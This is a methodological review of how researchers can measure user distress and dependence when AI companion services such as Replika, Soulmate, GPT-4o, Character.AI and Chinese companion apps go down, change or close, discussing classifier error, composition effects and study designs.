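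The Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought* recounts that Pury, who was looking for signs of courage, noticed the problem because her spreadsheet showed the messages line by line. A researcher studying a companion outage should likewise read the messages containing the words that contribute most to the result. Forums also have automated messages. For example, a moderation bot may post the same reply under every new complaint, and if that reply apologises for "lost" chats, it adds a sad word to every thread. Removing bots and duplicate texts solves this part of the problem, but people also write "down" and "crash" to describe the outage itself.

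### Why most flagged posts can be wrong

When distress is rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts, or 2 percent, are distressed, and that the classifier flags 90 percent of these (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 percent of the other posts unflagged (its specificity). It then flags 180 distressed posts and 980 others. That makes 1,160 flagged posts, or 11.6 percent of all posts, and only about 16 percent of the flagged posts are distressed.

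A researcher who reported that 11.6 percent of users were distressed would be badly wrong. A change over time can still be informative, though. If $\pi$ is the true share of distressed posts and $f$ is the share the classifier flags, then

$$f = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\pi.$$

False alarms add a constant 10 percentage points to the flagged share, which disappear when the researcher subtracts one period from another. If true distress rises from 2 to 5 percent during an outage, the flagged share rises from 11.6 to 14.0 percent. The measured rise is 2.4 points instead of 3, so the classifier gets the direction of the change right but understates its size by a fifth.

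This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and outage vocabulary could easily change them. Suppose nobody becomes more distressed, but words like "lost" and "crash" reduce specificity from 90 to 87 percent. The flagged share then rises from 11.6 to 14.5 percent, a larger rise than the true increase in distress produced. An error of this size could account for the whole 2.5-point effect in the earlier worked example. A comparison forum wouldn't reveal this error, because people whose companion is working have no reason to write about crashes.

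Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used classifiers trained on forum posts to study Replika users and reported an average accuracy of about 0.90. That figure comes from test data held out from training, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers would be wrong about posts on a companion forum during an outage.

The researcher therefore has to check a sample of posts by hand, including some from inside the outage window. In the example of the false rise, the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly falls from about 16 to 12 percent. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 flagged posts from each period, far more than a short outage is likely to produce. For an outage with several hundred posts, it would be better for two people to read all of them, along with a similar number from ordinary evenings.

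### When newcomers change the average

A forum's distress share can also rise without any change in how its members feel, simply because different people are posting. This is called a composition effect. Suppose a forum normally has 200 posts in an evening, 20 of them distressed. On the night of an outage, its regulars write the same 200 posts as usual, but first-time posters add 700 more.

| | Ordinary evening | Evening of the outage |
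|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 20 of 200 posts distressed | 20 of 200 |
| Newcomers | No posts | 88 of 700 |
| Whole forum | 20 of 200 (10 percent) | 108 of 900 (12 percent) |

The share rises by 2 points even though the regulars haven't changed. The newcomers might have been just as unhappy the night before, when they had no reason to visit the forum.

Newcomers can also hide a real effect. Suppose the outage doubles the regulars' distressed posts from 20 to 40, while the newcomers mostly make jokes and only 20 of their 700 posts are distressed. The share of distressed posts on the forum falls to 60 out of 900, or 6.7 percent, even though the regulars wrote twice as many of them.

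The best remedy is to follow the same people before and during the outage. The baseline has to cover several weeks, because someone who posts three times a week will usually have written nothing during the same two hours the evening before. This method excludes people who post only when something goes wrong, who may include some of the most dependent users, so researchers should report newcomers separately instead of discarding them.

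Counting authors instead of posts prevents a few people from dominating the result. If 22 newcomers wrote all 88 distressed posts, four each, and the other 612 posts came from 612 different newcomers, then 12.6 percent of the posts were distressed, but only 3.5 percent of the newcomers wrote a distressed post. Writing four times may itself be a sign of distress, so both figures are useful.

Separating posts about the outage from other posts also helps. If regulars also write more unhappily about their jobs or families that evening, technical vocabulary can't explain the change. If the rise in measured distress appears only in posts about the outage, the cause could be either withdrawal distress or a classifier misreading the word "down" as sadness. Excluding those posts would be a mistake, because someone who misses a companion is likely to say so there.

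Researchers should always report how many posts there were. In the first example, the number of distressed posts rose more than fivefold, from 20 to 108, while their share rose by a fifth. Either figure alone would be misleading. In their study of disruptions, Do and colleagues applied the same kind of classifiers to 7.1 million posts and comments. They measured daily shares for whole communities, so an influx of newcomers could have affected their estimates.

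### Following Replika users for two years

Yuan and colleagues followed individuals instead. They began with 10,643 people who had posted on the forum r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025, and kept the 3,451 whose posts contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". They then collected everything each of these people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

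They compared these users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and people from r/aww and r/movies who didn't post about AI assistants. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of poor mental health, and then compared people with similar estimates. After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained, with between 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group.

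The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates for the share of a person's posts and comments that a classifier flagged, in percentage points.

| Language suggesting | Compared with users of other chatbots | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
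| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

These are increases of about one post in a hundred. The paper also gives relative differences between the groups, such as 63 to 106 percent for loneliness, which sound far more alarming. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people. Their grief-related language became more intense and more positive in tone compared with the chatbot and voice assistant groups, but not compared with people who didn't post about AI.

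The other results are consistent, so Replika users' language probably did become more distressed, but it is less clear that Replika was the reason. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary of the study by the research institute HIIT, calls it one of the first causal examinations of the question. But it also reports that the 18 companion users interviewed for the study had often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A woman whose marriage ended in March might download Replika in April and write sadder posts all summer. Matching her with someone whose previous year looked similar would do little to correct for this, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such events.

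Another weakness is the starting date, since a person's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they start using the app, and people often join a forum because something has gone wrong. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the second month of the period from which the researchers drew their sample. Some people probably first posted to protest the removal, in which case the study partly measures the effects of losing a feature. The year after the first post also includes posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a more natural topic than in r/movies.

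A study of an outage could use the same design and avoid the worst of these problems. The researcher would match people who already posted regularly in the affected forum with regulars in the comparison forum, and the server fault would set the same starting date for everyone. Such a study might find an effect, since some interview participants compared losing access to losing "something very precious".

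### Do posts match what people feel?

Counting the emotion words in a person's posts is a poor way to tell how that person feels. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) combined four studies in which young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. These reports did not predict, and were not predicted by, the emotion words the same people used on Facebook. Simulations with more observations produced significant relationships, but in half of the models these ran in the wrong direction. Ratings by human judges who read the posts did predict how people felt. The studies took place in the United States and the Netherlands between 2011 and 2014 and covered 6 to 14 days for each person.

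*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* found something similar in 2015. Among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, people's emotion words had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 with their own reports of emotion. *Sharing feelings online* (Settanni and Marengo, 2015) was more encouraging. It found that, among 201 Italian adults, those who were more depressed or anxious expressed negative emotions on Facebook more often. These findings are compatible, because someone who is depressed for months may write more sad posts than other people even if the words in any one post are a poor guide to how they felt that evening. An outage study has to measure how people felt over that shorter period.

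Text is a much better measure of emotion for large groups. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) used 268,128 mood reports collected from readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* over 20 days in November 2020. Each day's reports were compared with the emotional tone of posts in the newspaper's forum, and the correlation was 0.93. For posts by Austrian Twitter users it was 0.63, or 0.90 if Twitter was assumed to lag by a day. A one-day lag would ruin a study of a two-hour outage, though it wouldn't matter in a study of national mood.

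Individual quirks cancel out in a large group. One person jokes when miserable and another exaggerates, but they do so every day, so a change in the average mostly reflects something that affected everyone. The forum in the Austrian study had about 22,600 posts a day. For a companion forum with 200 posts during an outage, chance errors in the average would be about ten times as large. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that all the posts share, such as a classifier misclassifying the word "crash".

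An outage study needs measures of negative emotion, and these also performed worst. On the newspaper's forum, the frequency of LIWC's negative words barely correlated with mood (0.03), while that of positive words correlated strongly (0.81). Pellert and colleagues suspect that Austrians swear and complain in dialect, which the German word list doesn't cover. Companion forums have their own slang and nicknames, which word lists may also miss, so a researcher should check whether cheerful language declines during an outage as well as whether sad language increases.

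*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly survey of about 2,000 people. Most correlations between the two were between 0.5 and 0.8, similar to the agreement between weekly polls before the 2020 American election. The correlation for sadness was the most stable. When a trained classifier measured fear in the tweets, the correlation was 0.79 up to October 2020, a period that included the start of the pandemic, and 0.30 afterwards. A classifier may therefore detect the emotional effect of a national emergency but miss smaller changes.

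Tweets containing sad words were also 75 percent more likely than others to refer to a third person. Many people were apparently describing someone else's feelings, which may help explain why the tweets matched the mood of the whole country. On a companion forum, users may be describing feelings they attribute to the chatbot. A classifier could easily count the fear in "My Rep was so scared when I logged back in" as the user's rather than the character's.

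### How well language models do

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* that language models' ratings of emotional material closely match people's. But a reader's rating of a text may differ from what its author felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* by collecting 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

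The study scored the labels from 0 to 1, giving credit for finding the author's emotions and for not adding others. The models averaged 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the author averaged 0.32, and people who differed in at least two of these averaged 0.28. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones should do better, but some of the errors occurred because the post lacked relevant information, which a better model can't recover. Reddit comments often made little sense without the conversation around them, and many authors said they had felt neutral when they wrote posts full of emotional language.

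A newer model did well under easier conditions. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 to label short texts by American service workers, who had also rated their own feelings. The labels correlated with those ratings at 0.67 for how pleasant the feeling was and 0.55 for how energised the person felt, which is far better than counting words. However, the workers were answering the question "How are you feeling?", and forum users get no such prompt. When the researchers tried to predict how a person's mood would change by the next entry, their best models used only earlier ratings, not the text.

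People's language can also change without a matching change in the mood they report. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial, randomly assigned people to a chatbot for mindfulness training or a general chatbot. The tone of participants' writing improved more with the mindfulness chatbot, but the difference in their own mood ratings was not statistically significant. The emoji-based ratings may have been too crude to detect an effect, or the training may have mainly changed how people wrote. An outage also changes what people write about, so a change in the tone of their posts would be ambiguous in the same way.

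For now, a language model given the whole thread is probably the best way to label a large number of outage posts. Researchers should test its labels by asking a sample of the posters how they felt, since agreement with other readers is a weaker test.

### People who leave no posts

The 10,643 people in Yuan and colleagues' initial sample are about one in 2,800 of the 30 million users Replika had reached by 2024. Many of the 30 million must have stopped using the app long ago, but the people who post are still clearly a small minority of users. Yuan and colleagues think people who post are probably more involved with their companions than other users are, and feel less stigma about having a companion.

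Some evidence suggests that forum posts can reflect the feelings of people who don't post. The Austrian survey was open to all of the newspaper's readers, including those without a forum account, and the forum still tracked their mood. But those readers were all living through the same pandemic. Although a companion's users also lose access together, the outage may be a nuisance to one and very distressing to another, and how upset they are could be related to whether they post. Someone who confides only in her companion won't post about being upset, and a casual user who barely minds the outage won't post either, so researchers can't know in advance whether the posts will understate or overstate users' distress.

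Some users talk in private groups, where researchers can't follow them without permission. If outsiders arrive to mock people for missing a chatbot, the most upset members may move to a private group that same evening. The outage would then reduce the distress visible on the public forum, even as the people who had left felt worse.

Researchers who collect posts long after an outage will miss those that have been deleted. Garcia and colleagues used only tweets that were still available in July 2021, up to two years after they were written. The missing tweets may matter little in a study of national mood. After an outage, however, someone who posted in desperation at night might well delete the post out of embarrassment once the companion is back. Moderators may also remove repeated complaints and posts about self-harm. A researcher who collects the posts a month later will therefore underestimate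 users' distress. Counting posts as they appear and again a month later would show how many had been removed, without the researcher having to keep the text of deleted posts.

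## What happened when companion services changed or closed

Most research on losing an AI companion concerns disruptions rather than outages. Disruptions are lasting changes by the provider, often deliberate and sometimes announced. People who lose a companion this way have good reason to think it won't come back, so they may grieve, whereas grief would be an odd response to a server fault that will probably end soon. Their posts are some of the best evidence of how much companions can matter to people, but they are weaker evidence of dependence, because a person can grieve for something without depending on it.

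### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that had flirted with their users a week earlier now answered advances with "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

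De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums between 1 January and 2 February 2023 with 9,721 posts from the rest of February. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, or from about 25 to 38 percent of all posts, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60 a day. The negative share had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly around another update in June 2023. These comparisons work like placebo tests and make it very unlikely that the season or ordinary complaints about updates explain the rise in negative posts. They don't rule out a change in who was posting, because the forums had four times as many posts a day after the removal and some of the writers were probably new.

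Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of posts. The share grew fivefold but was still only about one post in 150. The word "refund" appeared in 321 posts, five times as many as mentioned mental health problems, so anger over a paid service was far more visible than illness.

The team also read some of the posts. Of 100 that software had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Of 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Automatic labelling therefore overstated how many people were struggling. "Joyful" posts had also increased, but they were mostly jokes, irony, tips for getting round the filter and fond memories of the old companion.

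An expanded version of this research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT from 30 days before to 30 days after a major update to each. According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. The two versions' figures for Replika match after the removal but differ before it, so the rise was between 13 and 25 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted.

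Replika kept working throughout February 2023. Someone who needed company at night could still talk to the same companion about almost anything but sex. The outcry therefore mostly shows how people react when a partner suddenly turns cold, and is weak evidence of how they react to having nobody to talk to. On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version. Both sets of data end before that date, so they can't show whether those users' distress then disappeared.

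De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. A randomly chosen half read that their companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, and the rest read that it had not changed. Within each group, some also read that they could return to the original. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 51 among people with a cold companion and no way back, 39 among those with a cold companion who could go back, and 8 among those with an unchanged companion and no mention of going back.

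An outage is closer to the reversible case, provided users believe their companion will return. If these imagined reactions are a fair guide, most of the mourning would remain even if users believed this, though silence from a broken server may not feel like rejection the way coldness does. In the experiment, when the companion had not changed, mentioning the option to go back raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Telling users during an outage that all characters have backups could similarly worry someone who had never thought of losing them.

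### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, a companion app, shut down later in 2023. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around that time for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). According to Do and colleagues' summary of her findings, most experienced the closure as a complicated loss, both emotional and technological, and many described it as a literal or metaphorical death. Many also tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

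A sample of 58 volunteers can't show how common such reactions were, and nobody had measured how these people felt before they heard the news. But their attempts to rebuild their companions show that they were attached to a particular character, since someone who only wanted company could have started with a ready-made one, which takes less effort. To learn whether they were also dependent, researchers would need to know how they coped if the copy was poor.

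Soulmate gave users about a week's notice, which probably reduced their distress. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, also summarised by Do and colleagues, people who were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. The difference was larger for those who were more attached. Outages come without warning, so part of the distress they cause may be due to their suddenness and avoidable with an hour's notice.

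### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many people knew as ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI had advertised the new model in advance, but some users complained that they had lost the old one without notice. They organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that access through OpenAI's API ended in February 2026.

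Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, coded 1,482 posts by people protesting the loss of GPT-4o. About 27 percent (402 posts) expressed relational attachment, such as describing the model as a companion. About 13 percent (192) expressed practical reliance, for example on working methods built around how GPT-4o typically responded, and 93 posts expressed both.

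If relying on the model for work and being attached to it were unrelated, about 52 posts would express both ($402 \times 192 / 1{,}482$). The actual number is nearly twice that, so people who relied on the model for work were more likely than other posters to be attached to it. This overlap makes it hard to separate the two groups by asking people what they use a chatbot for. About two thirds of the posts expressed neither, so the most prominent posts in a protest, such as those about bereavement, may not be typical.

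A later and larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted the reasons users gave for keeping GPT-4o. Trust and relational continuity was the largest category, at 23 percent of all reasons. Together with the model's style and the quality of its answers, it made up 41 percent. Users also cited their rights to information, choice and fair treatment, which a customer can feel strongly about without being attached to the model.

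Emotionally attached users were heavily overrepresented among those who complained about the launch of GPT-5. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum up to the end of November 2025. During the launch, from 7 to 14 August, users wrote 1,332 posts complaining about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these posts (30.5 percent) involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI reports that only about 2 percent of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social or emotional matters.

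The two percentages measure different things, since a person who uses ChatGPT mostly for work can still complain about losing a friend. The contrast shows that usage figures are a poor guide to who will be upset by a change. It can't show how many users were upset, because 406 posts are very few compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

Dai and colleagues also separated posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy from posts about feeling attached to it. They counted 2,253 posts about support and 2,926 about attachment over the three years, with only 364 in both groups. Among posts about attachment alone, 6.6 percent complained of a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0 percent of posts about support alone. People who used ChatGPT for emotional support seem to have minded a change of model much less than people who were attached to a particular model.

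### How users interpret a loss

Users can react quite differently to the same event depending on what they think has happened. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, collected 307,717 posts from five communities devoted to relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500, one post in ten discussed losing, leaving or being cut off from a companion. The researchers used a language model to find more such posts and analysed them using grounded theory, which builds categories from close reading instead of starting with a hypothesis.

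People's reactions varied with whom they held responsible, whether they thought the loss was final, how human they considered the companion, and who had ended the relationship. Intense grief tended to accompany a strong belief in the companion's humanity. People who had chosen to leave showed more signs of closure. Those who thought the change was reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it.

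These are patterns in what people wrote, so they don't establish causes. A very attached user may both see the companion as human and grieve for it, without one causing the other. During an outage, attempts to fix things may not indicate dependence. A user who tries to log in every ten minutes at 2 a.m. may be doing so because an outage is obviously reversible and the next attempt might work. Repeated attempts would be better evidence of dependence if they continued after the company had announced that service would not return before morning.

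One man in the study, who was married with children, had role-played a prince with a female knight who protected him. He noticed that he was thinking about the game constantly and deleted the app. Afterwards he felt empty and broken. He had shown some signs of dependence before he deleted it, but he managed to stop. The emptiness could be grief, withdrawal distress or both.

### Nineteen disruptions in one analysis

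Replika's case may not be typical, because it involved sex, a regulator and a subscription all at once. Do and colleagues looked for disruptions across 79 widely used apps that people could use for companionship, and searched separately for services that had already closed. They found 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Eleven removed a companion, a model or a whole service. Others limited how much people could chat or what they could chat about, and four replaced the model behind a companion that otherwise stayed available. Safety or legal pressure was a reason for half of the 30 events.

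Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to study. The researchers gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 related forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it began. They also collected posts for the same dates from three comparison forums: r/movies for the general mood online, r/mentalhealth for anything affecting mental health, and r/alexa for talk about a different conversational technology. They used classifiers to label each post for anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score language related to grief.

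The model is an interrupted time series fitted to all 19 events together. Leaving out a term for similarities between events on the same platform, it is

$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \lambda_i^{\top} x_{it} + D_{it}\,(\theta_i + \psi_i t).$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the expected share of posts with a given label on day $t$ of event $i$, and the left side is the logarithm of its odds. $\alpha_i$ is the usual level, $\beta_i$ is the earlier trend, and $x_{it}$ is the levels in the comparison forums that day, weighted by $\lambda_i$. $D_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when the disruption begins. $\theta_i$ is the immediate jump, and $\psi_i$ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The model treats each event's jump as the sum of a common average, an adjustment for four risk factors, and a remainder specific to that event.

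For an event with average risks, the odds of anxious expression rose by 10.1 percent, of suicidal expression by 11.5 percent, and of stress by 5.8 percent. Grief-related language became more emotionally intense. The average changes in depression and loneliness were too uncertain to report.

An 11.5 percent rise in the odds of suicidal expression can mean only a small change in the share of posts that contain it. If that share is normally 2.0 percent, the odds are $0.02/0.98 = 0.0204$. An 11.5 percent rise makes them 0.0228, which corresponds to a share of 2.2 percent, or about one extra post in 450. Because the subject is suicide, even this increase would matter if it reflected a real change in how people felt.

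The four risk factors explain some of the variation between events. Each increase in the table is how much more the odds rose in events where the factor was present than in events where it was absent.

| Risk factor | Events with it, of 30 | Additional immediate rise in odds |
|---|---|---|
| The change removed or restricted something that users needed for the relationship | 22 | Suicidal expression 46%, loneliness 35%, stress 12%, depression 10% |
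| The company gave no practical help, such as a way to export chats | 22 | Loneliness 49%, depression 8% |
| The company gave no adequate explanation beforehand | 20 | None reported, though depression grew faster over the following days |
| The change directly affected children or other vulnerable people | 9 | None reported |

The finding about practical help with the transition is the most useful one for companies, because they can provide that help even when they can't avoid the change. The finding about vulnerable people offers almost no reassurance, because few events involved them. One that did was the closure of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, and children that age don't post their reactions on Reddit.

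### How far to trust the estimates

To exclude routine updates, Do and colleagues included most changes only if users had a documented negative reaction. They exempted closures and complete losses of access because they considered the consequence for the relationship obvious. The requirement is understandable, but it selects events partly on the outcome. A change that users accepted calmly could not enter the study, so the average applies to disruptions that caused trouble and would overstate the effect of changes in general. The researchers acknowledge that their list may overrepresent controversial events and recommend that future studies choose events without regard to how users reacted.

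The result for suicidal expression is also less certain than the main estimate suggests. Its 95 percent interval runs from a 1 percent fall in odds to a 25 percent rise, which includes the possibility of no change. The researchers kept the result because they ranked their results by the chance that each estimate has the wrong sign, then kept as many as they could while the average chance stayed at or below 5 percent. The interval for suicidal expression implies a chance of roughly 4 percent. For the intensity of grief language, the chance is about 10 percent, but more certain results in the same set bring the average down. This is a legitimate way to handle many outcomes at once, but for suicidal expression in particular, an increase is probable and its size is unknown.

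Timing is another weakness, because each event has a single starting date although many had several stages. Soulmate users knew about the closure a week in advance, so some of their distress may have fallen in the period that the model treats as normal. OpenAI's partial restoration of GPT-4o could have reduced distress during the period treated as disrupted. Both would make the estimated effects too small. Some changes also reached users gradually or on dates that nobody recorded exactly. Daily figures make the timing even less precise, though this matters less for a lasting loss than for a short outage.

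Combining the average with the first row of the table suggests, more strangely, that suicidal expression fell when the relationship wasn't interrupted. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full 30, the average change in log-odds for suicidal expression was about $0.109 + 0.376 \times 8/30 = 0.21$ where the relationship was interrupted and $0.109 - 0.376 \times 22/30 = -0.17$ where it wasn't. A normal share of 2.0 percent would rise to about 2.5 percent in the first case and fall to 1.7 percent in the second. A clumsier chatbot is unlikely to make its users less suicidal. A more likely explanation is that hundreds of people came to complain about the new model, which diluted the share of posts on darker subjects. The uncertainty is large enough that the fall could be due to chance, but a composition effect of this kind could distort the other estimates too.

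Grief-related language also became more positive where the relationship was interrupted, and more negative where companies offered no practical help. Both intervals include zero, so there may be no change to explain. If the positive shift is real, it may be because farewells to a companion can contain many words such as "love" and "grateful", which a word list would score as cheerful. De Freitas's team found much the same when they read the "joyful" Replika posts.

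Do and colleagues describe their results as changes in what communities express in public, not in anyone's clinical condition, and accept that other events could have contributed. They also note that 19 events are few for comparing four risk factors, each reduced to a yes or no. The exact percentages deserve much less confidence than the broad finding, which is still plausible. Distressed language rose after disruptions on quite different platforms, and it rose most where people lost something they needed for the relationship.

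### Character.AI's age cutoff

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them for minors on 25 November. Adults could still chat, so researchers can compare users who lost access with users who kept it, which was not possible in any of the other disruptions.

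A user aged 17 years and 11 months is much like one aged 18 years and 1 month, apart from having lost the chats. If loneliness differs abruptly between the two, the loss is a good candidate for the cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose that loneliness averages 43 on a 100-point scale just below the age limit and 41 just above it. If 60 percent of the younger group really lost access and nobody in the older group did, the estimated effect on those who lost it is

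$$\frac{43 - 41}{0.60 - 0} \approx 3.3 \text{ points.}$$

The 60 percent matters because the age cutoff doesn't keep all young people out. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement as weak, since young people can easily sign up with a false age. Those who most want to keep their companion are presumably the most likely to lie. The company's records would list them as adults, and the comparison would make losing access look harmless or even beneficial. Researchers would need true birth dates, for example from a survey that was already following teenagers.

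Turning 18 brings other changes, such as leaving school, but researchers could check for their effects by making the same comparison a year earlier, when both groups had access. The study would also have to focus on the first weeks after the cutoff, because by the following summer, people who had just turned 18 would have recently regained access after months without it and could no longer represent people who had never lost it.

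No causal study of the cutoff seems to exist yet, and the available evidence comes from users' own accounts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that several users called the ban "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some teenagers supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing comfort and creative play. The restrictions mattered most to those who had made companions part of how they coped. A survey could identify such people in advance by asking users what they do after a bad day. Researchers could then test whether the cutoff affected them more than it affected people who used the app for fun.

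Character.AI users faced a rarer situation a year later, when the company's bankruptcy threatened the service but did not interrupt it. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users on 12 October that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer on 2 December and said that the platform would continue. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the sale includes 21 million user accounts and still faces a court hearing in December and opposition from state regulators.

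For those seven weeks, users could still talk to their characters on most days but had reason to fear losing them for good. Their distress in that time can't have been withdrawal, except during the outages. If distress rose on 12 October and fell on 2 December, a researcher could estimate how much fear of deletion alone contributes to it. The researcher could then use the 28 October outage to estimate what losing access added to the existing fear.

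### The Chinese closures of July 2026

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and sustain an emotional relationship. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes that the rules explicitly ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors. Companies nevertheless closed features that adults were using. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion characters as soon as the rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October to move theirs to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them.

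Researchers could use the different schedules for a difference-in-differences study, because both groups of users heard the same news and faced the same law but lost their companions in different ways. Suppose a distress score rises by 5 points among Qwen's users in the second half of July and by 2 points among Doubao's. If Doubao's users could still talk to their characters, their 2-point rise would mostly reflect dread of the coming loss. The other 3 points among Qwen's users would be the effect of being cut off, which is closer to withdrawal distress than anything the Reddit studies measured.

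What this comparison would test depends on whether Doubao's grace period let users keep talking to their companions until October or only transfer them. Sixth Tone reports that both companies scrapped their companion features on the same day, so a researcher would have to establish this first. If conversations stopped in July, the comparison would test whether being able to move a companion softens its loss. Moving one doesn't always work. Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers aren't connected, and one user who tried gave up because Maoxiang had advertisements and the AI kept falling out of character.

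Nobody seems to have published such a comparison either. *When AI Companions Disappear* examines how users understood the closures through their arguments and collective protest, including their case for safeguards within conversations instead of complete withdrawal. It does not estimate how the closures affected them. The period from July to October is over, so an estimate would have to rely on posts that still exist or on surveys that happened to be running then.

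### What grief says about dependence

People grieve when they believe someone or something is gone for good, but they can feel withdrawal distress even when the loss is temporary. After a permanent closure they may feel both, and "I miss him so much" could express either.

Grief by itself isn't a sign that anything was wrong with the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand, and mourning a pet is not usually taken as a sign of worrying dependence. The same users expected to be equally disappointed at losing Replika and losing their favourite app, at 75 for both. Mourning set the companion apart, so a questionnaire that asked only about disappointment or frustration would have missed the difference.

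Timing can help separate grief from withdrawal distress. Grief can begin when a change or closure is announced, while the companion is still available, and a credible promise to restore the companion should bring relief at once. Withdrawal distress should begin when access ends and last until the person regains access or adjusts. A user who cries about the notice in early July and is calm by August has probably been grieving. One who feels fine until the service closes, then can't sleep and searches every night for another chatbot, looks more dependent.

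Sixth Tone's interviews with Chinese users show how hard it is to judge dependence from the outside. A student named Li had talked to her character, Scaramouche, for more than five hours a day. After losing him, she searched other platforms for a replacement but found none that was good enough. Tang had treated her characters as a tool for developing stories, but she was still "shocked and helpless" when the notice came. Li and Tang might have written much the same forum post, even though they had used their characters differently.

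The clearest evidence of dependence comes from a woman named Chen, who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her former boyfriend. The article describes her use as an addiction, and the chats had made her cling to the past even before the service closed. Her grief after the closure adds little evidence of dependence, since she might have grieved as much for a companion that had done her good.

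How long distress lasts would be more informative than how strong it is at first. Do and colleagues estimated that the odds of loneliness rose by an extra 49 percent where companies gave no practical help, and that this difference then shrank by about 3.8 percent a day. At that rate it would disappear in ten or eleven days. Users may have adjusted quickly, which would be evidence against widespread dependence on those companions. But the loneliest users may also have stopped visiting their app's forum because the app no longer had anything to offer them. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by following the same people for several months and asking about sleep, work and friends as well as sadness.

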